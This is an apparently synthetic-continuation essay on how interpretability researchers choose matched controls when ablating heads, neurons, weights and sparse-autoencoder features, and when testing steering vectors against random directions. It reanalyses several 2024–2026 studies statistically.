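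Head 28 ranks fourth in the layer. A randomly picked head would rank fourth or higher with a probability of 4/32, or 0.125. The first and fourth heads differ by only two of the 30 attempts. Bektursun also trained the robot controller from five different random starting points. Head 28 did more damage than head 5 every time (p = 0.039), but on average only 1.82 times as much. The original ratio of 3.2 was the highest of the five.

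An appendix compares head 28 with the three heads closest to it on each of several attributes:

| Controls in the same layer | Average fall in success rate (percentage points) | Head 28's fall relative to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| original control: head 5 | 16.7 | 3.2 times |
| closest in activation norm: heads 19, 8 and 5 | 18.9 | 2.8 times |
| closest in relative variability of activation: heads 8, 5 and 19 | 18.9 | 2.8 times |
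| closest in output-weight norm: heads 25, 18 and 22 | 45.6 | 1.2 times |

The two ratios of 2.8 come from the same three heads. One of these is the original control, so matching on activation added only two new heads. The appendix doesn't state how close the matches are, and in a layer of 32 heads, even the nearest matches to an extreme head may be quite different from it.

When the controls are matched on the norm of their output weights, the difference between head 28 and the controls almost disappears. But this result also depends on very few heads. Two of the three controls, heads 18 and 25, did more damage than head 28, while head 22 lowered the success rate by only about 20 points (calculated from the average). With one control at a time, the ratio of head 28's damage to the control's would range from 0.9 to 2.7. The comparison is therefore a strong reason to doubt that head 28 is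 special, but only weak evidence that the norm of its output weights explains the damage.

According to the abstract, head 28 keeps its rank after a regression adjusts for output-weight norm. This is compatible with the ratio of 1.2. In the regression on four attributes described earlier, output-weight norm hardly helps to predict damage across the 32 heads (p = 0.75). If the same is true when it is the only predictor, subtracting its predicted effect will barely change the order of the heads. The matched comparison, by contrast, uses only three heads near head 28, two of which happen to be very damaging. The paper does not list the adjusted ranks. Even if head 28 does keep its rank, that rank is fourth of 32, which was not statistically significant before the adjustment.

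Layer matching also raises a problem for attention to matching words, the property that led Bektursun to head 28. Among the 32 heads in its layer, those that attend more to matching words did less damage when ablated (a rank correlation of 0.37, p = 0.039). The paper's main evidence for a positive association comes from four simpler tasks, such as copying bits, and covers 192 heads in six layers. Of the five heads that ranked first or second in damage on at least one of these tasks, four were among the 38 with the highest word-matching scores. The paper gives a probability of 0.0013 that four random heads would all be in that group, and 0.006 that at least four out of five would be.

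These probabilities assume that heads in all six layers were equally likely to be picked, but the four heads are all in layers 26 and 27. A layer-matched calculation would draw one head from layer 26 and three from layer 27. If each of those layers contained 12 of the 38 high-scoring heads, the probability for the four heads would be about 0.017 instead of 0.0013. The association might well survive this correction, but the uniform calculation may overstate it.

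Bektursun also removed the same four heads together. On one task, associative recall, the model has to retrieve an item it saw paired with a cue. Removing all four heads raised the error rate on this task only from 0.05 to 0.07, where guessing gives 0.5. In the original experiment, removing just one of them had raised it by 0.097. Bektursun attributes this difference to the small networks around the model, which after retraining rely on different heads to do the same job. If so, a particular head's importance depends on the training run as much as on Gemma.

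Removing the four heads did much more damage on the other three tasks, raising error rates from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47. Bektursun did not remove four random heads for comparison, and that control might have done serious damage too. On the copying task, 42 of the 192 heads each raise the error rate by more than 0.05 when removed alone, so a random set of four has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. For binary addition there are 70 such heads, and the chance is 84%.

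### Which findings survived

| Finding | Closest control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: five heads matter more than others for copying | same layers | survived |
| Huang: the five heads matter specifically for copying | whole network only | not established |
| Kadir and Sonntag: two sets matter more than others for reading images | same layers, and image attention | survived |
| Kadir and Sonntag: any of twelve sets steers better than others | same layers | failed at the default strength |
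| *Borrowed Geometry*: one head does unusual damage | same layer and output-weight norm | mostly disappeared |

The masking result is the stronger of the two that survived matching. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by their attention, which could easily have been unrelated to whether the model depends on them. For five of the twelve sets, the advantage over layer-matched heads was absent or unclear.

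None of these studies matched whole sets of heads on both layer and contribution norm. The vectors that Huang's five heads write could still account for much of the difference. A researcher could measure the contribution norms of all 144 heads in an ordinary run of the model on the same prompts, then compare the candidate set with the layer-matched sets closest to it in norm. But each layer-matched set must take three heads from the nine that remain in the first layer. If the candidate's three heads write the longest vectors in that layer, even the closest of the 10,164 sets will be a poor match.

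## What happens to findings about neurons, weights and features when controls are matched?

Researchers can usually find control neurons or sparse-autoencoder features of similar average size in the same layer because models have so many of them, whereas this is often impossible for heads. But most features are inactive on most tokens, and an active feature adds a longer vector at some tokens than at others. Two features can therefore have similar average sizes even though ablating them at a given token removes very different amounts.

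### Reversed: features that rarely activate

In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested whether the rarest features of a trained dictionary matter more than random ones in Gemma-2-2B. Noël ablated each feature by subtracting its activation times its fixed vector from the residual stream. The candidate features came from the tenth of the dictionary that activates least often. The controls came from an untrained dictionary of random vectors and activated about as often.

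Noël measured how far each ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The comparison covered 40 features against 35, and the table gives the median ratio of a trained feature's effect to a control's.

| Measure of the effect | Median ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
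| KL divergence divided by the length of the vector removed | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

Rare trained features matter less than random ones on the first measure but more on the second, although both rows use the same features, prompts and ablations.

The raw and per-unit-length ratios differ because ablating the controls removed longer vectors. They differ by a factor of 2.5, so the control vectors must have been roughly 2.5 times as long (an estimate, since it is calculated from Noël's medians). For example, suppose ablating a trained feature removes a vector of length 4 and causes a divergence of 0.07, while ablating a control removes a vector of length 10 and causes a divergence of 0.10. The raw ratio is 0.7. Per unit of length, the effects are 0.0175 and 0.010, a ratio of 1.75.

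Matching on frequency did not prevent this. Frequency and length are correlated, with the median length removed rising from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features to 14.76 for the most frequent tenth, but features from two dictionaries can activate equally often and still write vectors of different lengths. Once Noël took length into account, frequency no longer predicted the effect in either dictionary, so length would have been the better attribute to match.

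The raw divergence measures how much the output changes when the model loses the feature where it is active, which is useful for deciding what to delete. The divergence per unit of length measures how sensitive the output is to movement along the feature's vector, which is useful for judging whether training has found important directions. A weakly active feature can score low on the first measure and high on the second if the output is sensitive to its direction.

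Dividing by length is only a rough correction because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to length. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so doubling the vector quadruples the divergence, and dividing by length still leaves a factor of two. Dividing by the squared length instead would raise the ratio from 1.7 to about 4. For very large changes, the divergence may grow more slowly than length. The trained features would still have the larger corrected effect unless the divergence grew more slowly than about the 0.4th power of length, so the direction of the corrected result is more certain than its size.

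### The token and the control dictionary

Candidate and control also differed in where Noël measured them. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the tokens where it is most active, and those tokens depend on the dictionary. Noël matched similar features across 15 pairs of dictionaries that Google released for Gemma-2-2B. Within a pair, 30% to 48% of the matched features were most active at the same token. Even among near-duplicates, the figure was at most about 60%.

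To test how much the choice of tokens matters, Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. When features were ablated at tokens selected separately for each dictionary, 7.6% of the variance in effects appeared to come from differences between dictionaries in the effects of particular features. When Noël ablated the same features at shared tokens, this share fell to zero, within the precision of the estimate. In Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared tokens. In one analysis of Gemma-2-2B, variation between tokens within the same feature and dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the total variance. If a candidate and a control are measured at different tokens, the difference in tokens can therefore affect the result more than the choice of feature.

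The size of the effect also depends on the choice of control dictionary. Using 240 features and dividing by length, Noël found that a trained dictionary's features had 2.10 times the effect of an untrained dictionary's. Another control dictionary had a trained encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active, but its output vectors had to stay close to their random starting values (a cosine of 0.8). Against this control, the ratio fell to 1.19 (interval 1.02 to 1.39).

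Noël attributes most of the original advantage to the encoder. This may overstate the encoder's role, because the constraint leaves considerable room for learning. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. With the other training choices unchanged, the ratio was 1.11 at a cosine of 0.8, with an interval that included 1, and 1.36 when Noël held the control's vectors closer to their starting values, at a cosine of 0.9.

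Some attributes of trained features cannot be matched in an untrained dictionary. One is how close a feature's vector is to its nearest neighbour. Trained dictionaries often contain several features with nearly the same vector, but random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never near-duplicates, so Noël considers matching on this attribute infeasible. In Google's dictionary, features with a closer neighbour had somewhat larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.22), although one might expect near-duplicates to make up for each other's loss.

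### Preserved: features for a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word or word fragment and its variants. They selected features whose output vectors pointed unusually clearly towards a single token's embedding, ablated each feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in that token's logit.

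Cho and colleagues compared each candidate feature with random features from the same dictionary that did not stand for a single token. Each control's average activation, over the tokens where it was active, had to be within a factor of two of the candidate's. They ablated the controls at the candidate's positions and measured the logit of the candidate's token. They describe using five controls per feature, but for one dictionary they list 7,878 controls for 2,626 features, which is three each. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, ablating the candidate features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

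Cho and colleagues also divided the features of two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries into quarters by activation. They compared the damage from candidates and controls using a rank correlation, which is 0 when neither tends to do more damage and 1 when the candidate does more in every pair. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 in the quarter with the weakest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 in the quarter with the strongest.

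Imperfect matching could explain part of this increase. A feature with an activation of 40 can have controls anywhere from 20 to 80. If weaker features are more common in that range, most of its controls will be below 40. Near the bottom of the distribution, a feature with an activation of 2 may have mostly stronger controls. The mismatch would then favour the candidate features in the top quarter and count against them in the bottom quarter, which makes the result for the bottom quarter more convincing.

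However, we would expect an increase even with perfect matching. If a feature's damage is proportional to its activation, and the controls have almost no effect on the token apart from noise, more strongly active features will differ more from the controls. The increase is therefore weak evidence about either the matching or the features.

A twofold mismatch in activation is also much too small to explain the main result. In Google's dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the median change in the logit was −0.0024 for the candidate features and −0.00006 for the controls, a 40-fold difference. Both changes are tiny, since a fall of 0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by only about a quarter of a percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median change for the candidate features was much larger, at −0.37.

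A more serious problem is that the controls may have had no effect because they were inactive where they were ablated. Cho and colleagues matched activation over the tokens where each control was active, but ablated the control at the tokens where the *candidate* was active. Ablating an inactive control removes nothing, and Cho and colleagues do not report how often this happened. At least 99.96% of control ablations left the token's rank within twice its original value, and the median change in rank was zero, which is what inactive controls would produce. If most controls were inactive, the comparison shows that single-token features have an effect, but not that they have more effect than comparable features.

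For shared tokens to solve the problem that Noël identified, the control must be active at those tokens, as Noël's shared-token design required. Cho and colleagues could similarly draw controls from features that are about as active as the candidate at the tokens where they ablate it.

### Matching on direction as well

The way Cho and colleagues selected features could also explain their result. They chose features whose vectors point towards a token's embedding and then measured that token's logit. Removing such a vector might lower the logit whatever role the feature plays in the model. They therefore looked for other features whose cosine to the token's embedding was within 0.02 of the chosen feature's.

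The median feature had between zero and two such controls in Google's dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, which contains 16,384 features per layer, and none in any of the four Llama-3.1-8B layers tested. Cho and colleagues used the five nearest features instead. The median match was off in cosine by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama.

Even so, the candidate features did significantly more damage in eight of nine layers. The exception was layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, where the two averages were equal. In the Llama layers, the gap was much smaller than the magnitude-matched controls suggested:

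| Llama-3.1-8B layer | Average logit change, candidate features | Average logit change, nearest controls | Controls' effect as a share of the candidate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 | 69% |
| 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 | 43% |
| 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 | 35% |
| 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 | 54% |

Controls with a much lower cosine reproduced between a third and two thirds of the effect, and closer matches might have reproduced more. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the controls reproduced only 7%.

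Cho and colleagues also pooled the 315 Gemma controls that fell within 0.02. These had almost no effect, and the cosine did not predict damage among the controls in general. But the comparison included all 590 candidate features, at least 275 of which had no control within that range. It would have been fairer to include only the features with a match.

It is debatable whether researchers should match controls on direction. Pointing towards a token may be part of what it means for a feature to represent that token, in which case matching on direction removes some of the property under study. Matching is appropriate for testing whether these features do more than write towards a token, and the evidence that they do is much weaker in Llama than in Gemma's later layers.

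### Preserved in part: neurons that break the model

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* that zeroing a very small number of neurons can make a language model fail every test they gave it. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row or column of a weight matrix in the MLPs or attention blocks. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a non-English language, and kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. They then removed more and more of the top-ranked neurons until the model's abilities collapsed, and called the resulting set keystone neurons.

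Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 90 of them, out of about 1.2 million. Removing them lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero, whereas removing 90 random neurons hardly changed it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, removing the random neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 70.6%.

A uniform draw of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of including a keystone neuron, so it mainly tests the effect of losing 90 non-keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues therefore added other controls. When they removed the same number of neurons drawn from a single type of weight matrix, such as the ones that compute attention queries, the Llama model's MMLU accuracy was between 70.2% and 71.8%. According to the paper, removing neurons with large weight norms or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse either.

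These results make the number of neurons, the type of matrix and the weight norm unlikely explanations. Layer is probably not the explanation in the Llama models either, because their keystone neurons are spread fairly evenly across depth. The main remaining explanation is activation: keystone neurons have unusually large and steady activations, so zeroing them removes far more than zeroing random neurons does. Matching on weight norm does not remove this difference, as McClendon and colleagues showed in their channel experiment.

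Whether the controls need to be matched on activation depends on the claim. The controls are enough to show that a model breaks when it loses its most consistently active neurons. But Ji and colleagues also conclude that keystone neurons are "not an arbitrary high-activation subset", and that conclusion requires a comparison with other highly active neurons. The closest available control for the 90 Llama neurons would be the neurons ranked 91st to 180th.

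The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of keystone and random neurons in two Qwen2.5 models by the same factor. Performance was much more sensitive to the keystone neurons, but the interventions differed in size because multiplying by the same factor changes large activations more than small ones. A 10% increase adds 4 to an activation of 40 but only 0.04 to an activation of 0.4.

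Ji and colleagues checked whether the collapse came from setting the neurons to an abnormal value. They replaced the keystone activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their averages over a response, or with their values at the response's first token. Accuracy was still zero on every benchmark.

It is less clear what the collapse consists of. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produces a readable answer. The Llama model also failed at language modelling, and its perplexity on web text rose from 11.8 to 522. In Qwen3-8B, all four accuracies also fell to zero, but perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after removing random neurons. It could still predict ordinary text quite well, so its scores may reflect a failure to write complete answers more than a loss of knowledge.

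### Unclear: neurons for Python constructs

Removing random neurons can impair a model's performance. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 random neurons out of about 1.2 million lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 94.2% to 63.8%, while the other three accuracies changed by less than two percentage points. Ji and colleagues report one random-control result per model, with no spread, so we can't tell whether this set of neurons was typical.

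Noël found that a few features have much larger effects than the rest. In samples of 300 features from each of nine dictionaries, the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, and the top 5% of features accounted for 36% to 73% of the total. In one comparison of 240 features, leaving out a single feature lowered the ratio of two variances from 42.1 to 7.2 but didn't change the ratio of medians. Estimates of the tail are also unstable. With about 200 control features, the share of trained features above the controls' 99th percentile could have been anywhere from 4.2% to 39.6%.

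*Calibrated concept profiles* ran into this problem with sets of neurons. The study identified the neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, that respond most to particular Python constructs, such as a `for` loop. For each construct, it compared prompts that used the construct with prompts where the same word appeared in another role, such as inside a comment. It divided each neuron's response by that neuron's normal variation and selected the top 5% (7,373 neurons). It then zeroed them and measured the model's loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token.

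For each of 16 constructs, the study compared the increase in loss for the selected neurons with the average increase for random sets of the same size. By the end of training, the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than random sets, and 14 of the 16 were above the random average. The difference varied widely between constructs, and for `try` statements it was 5.95 nats.

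When effects are this unequal, a difference measured in standard deviations also depends on how many random sets the researcher draws. Suppose that removing two particular neurons together raises the loss by 10 nats, while removing either one alone doesn't change it. A random set containing 5% of all neurons includes both about once in 400 draws. Suppose also that the effects of the other random sets have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and that the candidate's effect is 0.5 nats above their average.

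With 20 draws, there is a 95% chance that no random set contains both neurons, and the candidate then appears to be about 10 standard deviations above the mean. With 320 draws, there is a 55% chance that at least one set contains both, which greatly increases the measured spread. Over all possible sets, the standard deviation is about 0.5 nats, so the candidate is only one standard deviation above the mean, although it still ranks above more than 99% of random sets. The score falls from 10 to 1 because the few sets that contain both neurons inflate the standard deviation, but they hardly change the candidate's rank.

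Besides the ranks described earlier, the study used a sign test, which counts how many of the 16 constructs scored above the random average (p = 0.002 at the end of training). The test assumes that a random set has an even chance of scoring above that average. With a long upper tail in the random scores, fewer than half of random sets do, so the test is cautious in this respect. It also assumes that the constructs are independent, but their selected sets share many neurons, and one influential neuron could raise the scores of several constructs at once.

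The ranks are stronger evidence for individual constructs. Eight of the 16 selected sets beat all 320 random sets, whereas we would expect an average of about 0.05 to do so if the selected sets were no different from random ones.

The random sets matched the selected neurons only in number, so it remains unclear why the selected neurons matter more. The selection rule may reduce one source of bias, because it divides each neuron's response by its normal variation and so doesn't select neurons merely for having large activations. A neuron whose activation normally varies by 0.1 needs a response of only 0.2 to score 2, while one that varies by 10 needs a response of 20. But the selected neurons could still differ from random ones in layer or in how much the model depends on them for all code. Random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set would address the first possibility,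 and testing each set on the other 15 constructs would address the second.

### What matching on weight size leaves out

Individual weights are the smallest components that researchers remove, and the easiest to match on size. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* matched 1,000 weights using ten size groups per matrix, which controls for layer, matrix type and, approximately, weight size.

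Matching weights by size does not control for the activation that each weight multiplies. Removing a weight w that multiplies an input x changes one output by −w × x. If w is 0.02, the change has a size of 1 when x is 50 but only 0.002 when x is 0.1. A search for influential weights will tend to find those with large inputs, so removing them may do more damage than removing size-matched controls simply because their inputs are larger.

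Researchers could remove this difference by drawing each control from the same column of the matrix as the weight it is compared with. When the matrix multiplies a vector of inputs, all the weights in a column multiply the same input, so a control of the same size would change its output by the same amount on every prompt. The two weights would differ only in which output they affect.

Even when controls match a candidate set weight by weight, removing the whole set can have a different effect. Suppose removing each of ten weights changes an output by +1. Removing all ten changes the output by 10 if they feed the same one, but if they feed ten different outputs, the vector of changes has a length of √10, or about 3.2. A candidate set concentrated in a few rows of the matrix can therefore cause a much larger disturbance than scattered controls that match every weight exactly. Researchers can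 check for this by measuring how far removing each complete set moves the matrix's output on the same prompts.

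## Can a random direction be made comparable to a chosen one?

Researchers cannot make a new head to match a candidate head, but they can construct as many control directions as they need, with any length and at any angle to the candidate direction. They still have to decide which properties the control should share with the candidate. The usual control is a uniformly random vector of the same length, which has almost nothing else in common with the candidate.

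### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the candidate

Let v be a candidate direction of length 1 in d dimensions, and u a uniformly random vector of length 1. The cosine between them is u's coordinate along v. The squares of u's d coordinates add to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation (SD) is 1/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, the SD is 1/64, or about 0.016. Fewer than one random direction in ten billion has a cosine with v as high as 0.1.

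Drawing more random directions therefore never tests the candidate against directions similar to it. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for honesty, but a vector for formal language, with a cosine of 0.3 to the honesty vector, would change the behaviour just as much. The researcher could not feasibly draw enough random directions to discover this.

The test is also easy to pass. Under the earlier gradient approximation, if a vector has a cosine of only 0.05 with the gradient of the behaviour score in Llama-3.1-8B, adding a small amount of it would change the score more than about 99.9% of random vectors of the same length would.

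### Activations use few of the available directions

Real activations are far from evenly spread across directions. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In the model's middle layers, two random activations of the same kind had a cosine of about 0.75, whereas two random directions would almost always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

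Part of this overlap comes from a mean that all activations share. Researchers can subtract that mean, but the variance will still be unequal across directions. In the invented 1,000-dimensional space from earlier, ten directions share 90% of the variance equally. The cosine between two vectors drawn independently with that covariance has an SD of about 0.28, compared with 0.03 for uniform directions. Zeng and colleagues compared steering vectors extracted from text and from images for the same concept. For five of eight concepts, the cosine was between 0.14 and 0.60, far above their uniform baseline of ±0.03. In a space as uneven as the invented one, a cosine of 0.14 would not be unusual for independently drawn vectors.

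One remedy is to draw random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimated the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations, then moved each of 1,000 activations towards such a point in small steps. It also moved the same activations towards other real activations, which retain any structure that the mean and covariance don't capture.

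The choice of baseline changed how researchers understood an odd result about sparse autoencoders. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared an autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation with random points at the same distance from the original. In every layer, the reconstruction disturbed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee ruled out one simple explanation, that autoencoders shrink activations, and suspected a flaw in how researchers train them.

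Later that year, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison and confirmed the gap for uniformly random points. It also added controls that moved the activation in covariance-matched random directions and in directions taken from real activations. These generally came closer to the autoencoder's effect. In layer 6 the covariance-matched control had nearly the same effect, although other layers differed considerably. Much of the anomaly therefore seems to have come from a baseline that moved activations in directions the model is insensitive to.

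Unlike a uniformly random vector, the errors can also be partly predicted from the original activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

### Equal length is not an equal dose

Because the network normalises the stream before each block, the next block responds to how far a vector turns the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 50. A random vector is nearly always perpendicular to the stream, and a perpendicular vector turns it by 27 degrees. A vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 to the stream turns it by 19 degrees and lengthens it to 132. If the cosine is −0.5, the vector turns the stream by 30 degrees and shortens it to 87.

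Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied changes in direction and length separately in seven language models. Simple classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well from an activation's direction as from the whole vector, but did little better than guessing from its length alone. Length still affected the quality of the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting them grow modestly lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. Activation length also varied much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models, so adding the same vector turns some Gemma activations much further than others.

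Even two vectors that turn the stream by the same angle can disturb the output by different amounts. A researcher can measure that disturbance directly as a KL divergence. Suppose a researcher adds c × v to the stream, where v has length 1. As mentioned earlier, the divergence grows with the square of a small change, because it has its minimum at c = 0:

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in the stream. The number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which a token's log-probability changes as the stream moves along v, with each token weighted by its probability.

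Suppose a stream has only two dimensions. On neutral text, vᵀFv is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. On the task of interest, the behaviour score rises by 1 per unit moved along the first axis and by 0.3 per unit along the second.

| Matched on | Direction | Length added | KL on neutral text | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length | first axis | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| length | second axis | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
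| divergence | first axis | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| divergence | second axis | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The first direction looks more than three times as effective as the second when the two are matched on length, but only a third as effective when they are matched on divergence.

Both comparisons are valid. Matching on length tests which direction has more effect per unit of movement in the residual stream, and matching on divergence tests which has more effect for a given amount of disturbance elsewhere. Matching on divergence is usually closer to what people mean when they call a vector specific to a behaviour, but the result depends on the prompts used to measure the disturbance. The quadratic formula also holds only when the added vector is short, so researchers have to find the right length for each direction by trial and error.

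*What Does Activation Steering Control?* shows how unevenly an effect can be spread along a vector. The study built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, and these vectors largely favoured the option letter that had stood for the target answer during construction. It also identified a small set of directions, at most 16, that most affect the model's preference between option letters. The part of the steering vector along these directions had 15.4% of its squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder accounted for 1.0%. A uniformly random vector has less than 0.5% of its squared length in any 16 directions of these models, so a random control of equal length was bound to have little effect on the letters.

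A vector built from the gradients of the option letters had nearly twice the letter effect of the steering vector at the same length (0.417 compared with 0.215). So a vector that only promotes a letter would easily beat random directions, even though it has nothing to do with social norms.

### A test with 960 directions at equal divergence

In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues matched directions on divergence when they tested a steering vector against sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) in Qwen3-14B. They built the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between activations on pairs of contrasting answers. They added it in layer 28 at every position after the prompt and measured how far it moved the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions.

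Luo and colleagues compared the CAA vector with 320 directions from each of three families:

- uniformly random directions
- random directions within the eight directions along which activations vary most (the top eight principal components)
- sign-randomised directions, for which they recomputed the average after reversing each pair's difference with probability one half

The strength of each direction was adjusted until the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. The behaviour score was not used in this adjustment. The CAA vector moved that score by 4.232.

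| Family | SD of cosine with the CAA vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.232 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.014 | 0% | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues set the significance level at 0.01 in advance. At that level, the average effect passed against the first two families and failed against the third. The failure was narrow, since the effect would have passed if no more than two draws in the third family had exceeded it (calculated from the correction they used).

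The matching was also too loose to separate the CAA vector from the best sign-randomised directions. By the quadratic formula, effects grow with the square root of the divergence, so two otherwise identical directions with divergences of 0.09 and 0.11 could differ in effect by about 10%. The CAA vector led the 95th percentile of the sign-randomised family by only 3%.

Luo and colleagues also required the CAA vector not to do unusual harm on its worst questions, and it failed against all three families. They measured this harm by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.5 for the CAA vector. Nearly all the uniform directions did at least as well (adjusted p = 0.969). This measure can favour weak directions, since a direction that hardly changes any answer can't do much harm. Luo and colleagues did not establish how large a real effect this part of the test could detect, and they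 treat the failure as inconclusive.

The SD of 0.338 in the second family implies that roughly 90% of the CAA vector's squared length lies within the eight components, in a model with 5,120 dimensions. If the vector lay entirely within them, its cosines with random directions in that space would have an SD of 1/√8, or 0.354. A uniform random direction has, on average, 0.16% of its squared length there.

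### Why uniform directions had a quarter of the effect

The uniform directions raised the score by 1.120 on average, which is 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. If effects were proportional to the vector added, this average would be close to zero, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. The average must therefore come from a response that does not reverse when the vector is reversed. Perhaps any disturbance of this size makes the model's preferences less extreme. Matching on divergence may strengthen such a response, because vectors in directions to which the model is insensitive must be longer to reach the same divergence.

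Reversing the CAA vector moved the score by −3.898, so nearly all of the vector's effect depends on its sign. A general disturbance therefore can't explain the CAA result, but it does make a comparison with no intervention a poor guide to how much of an effect comes from the chosen direction.

Luo and colleagues then pooled all 960 directions and grouped them by their cosine with the CAA vector. Directions with an average cosine of 0.30 had 73% of its effect, those at 0.49 had 85%, and those at 0.90 had 97%. Once a direction is moderately similar to the CAA vector, further similarity adds little to its effect.

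Matching on divergence could itself produce this flat curve. At a fixed divergence κ, the quadratic formula gives

change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s)/√(vᵀFv),

where ∇s is the gradient of the behaviour score. Suppose that vᵀFv is 1 along the CAA vector and 0.1 at right angles to it, and that only movement along the CAA vector changes the score. For a direction with a cosine of 0.3, vᵀFv is 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.181. It therefore needs 1/√0.181, or 2.35, times the length to reach the same divergence. Its effect is 0.3 × 2.35 = 0.71 of the CAA vector's, close to the 73% that Luo and colleagues measured. At equal length, it would have only 30% of the effect.

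Luo and colleagues found the same flattening in a second experiment, where they constructed directions with chosen cosines to the gradient of the score. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. The CAA vector's cosine to the gradient was 0.154, which is low by ordinary standards but 11 SDs above what would be expected of a uniformly random direction.

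Matching on divergence therefore removes the unfair advantage that sensitive directions have, but it also makes the candidate harder to distinguish from directions that partly contain it. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the pooled families differ in more than their cosines.

### What sign randomisation removes and what it keeps

It may seem surprising that randomly reversing the pairs leaves so much of the original vector. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the n differences between paired activations. CAA averages them, and u is the direction of that average. A sign-randomised vector is

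(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half.

Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u). The signs are independent and average zero, so this component has an SD of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. For the same reason, the typical length of the whole vector is rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate SD of the cosine with the CAA vector:

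A = rms(dᵢ·u)/rms(|dᵢ|).

The √n cancels, so using more pairs does not make the sign-randomised directions less similar to the original.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has a part of length 0.6 along a shared direction and a part of length 0.8 along a direction of its own. In the ordinary average, the shared part stays at 0.6 and the individual parts shrink to a combined length of 0.08. With random signs, the individual parts still shrink to 0.08, but the shared part shrinks too, to about 0.06. The result is about a sixth as long as the ordinary average, but its two parts are in nearly the same proportion as in a single pair. Scaling it up to the same dose therefore restores much of the shared direction, which may point either way.

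Matching on dose thus discards one piece of evidence for the candidate, the length of its average. In this example, the long average shows that the pairs agree with one another, and random signs almost never produce an average that long.

For the CAA vector in Qwen3-14B, A is 0.606, close to the measured SD of 0.577. Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer from two related series of Qwen models. A was a good predictor of the SDs obtained by simulating sign reversals (r = 0.979), all of which were between 0.44 and 0.92. Calculating A needs only the stored activations, so any study that uses sign randomisation could report it.

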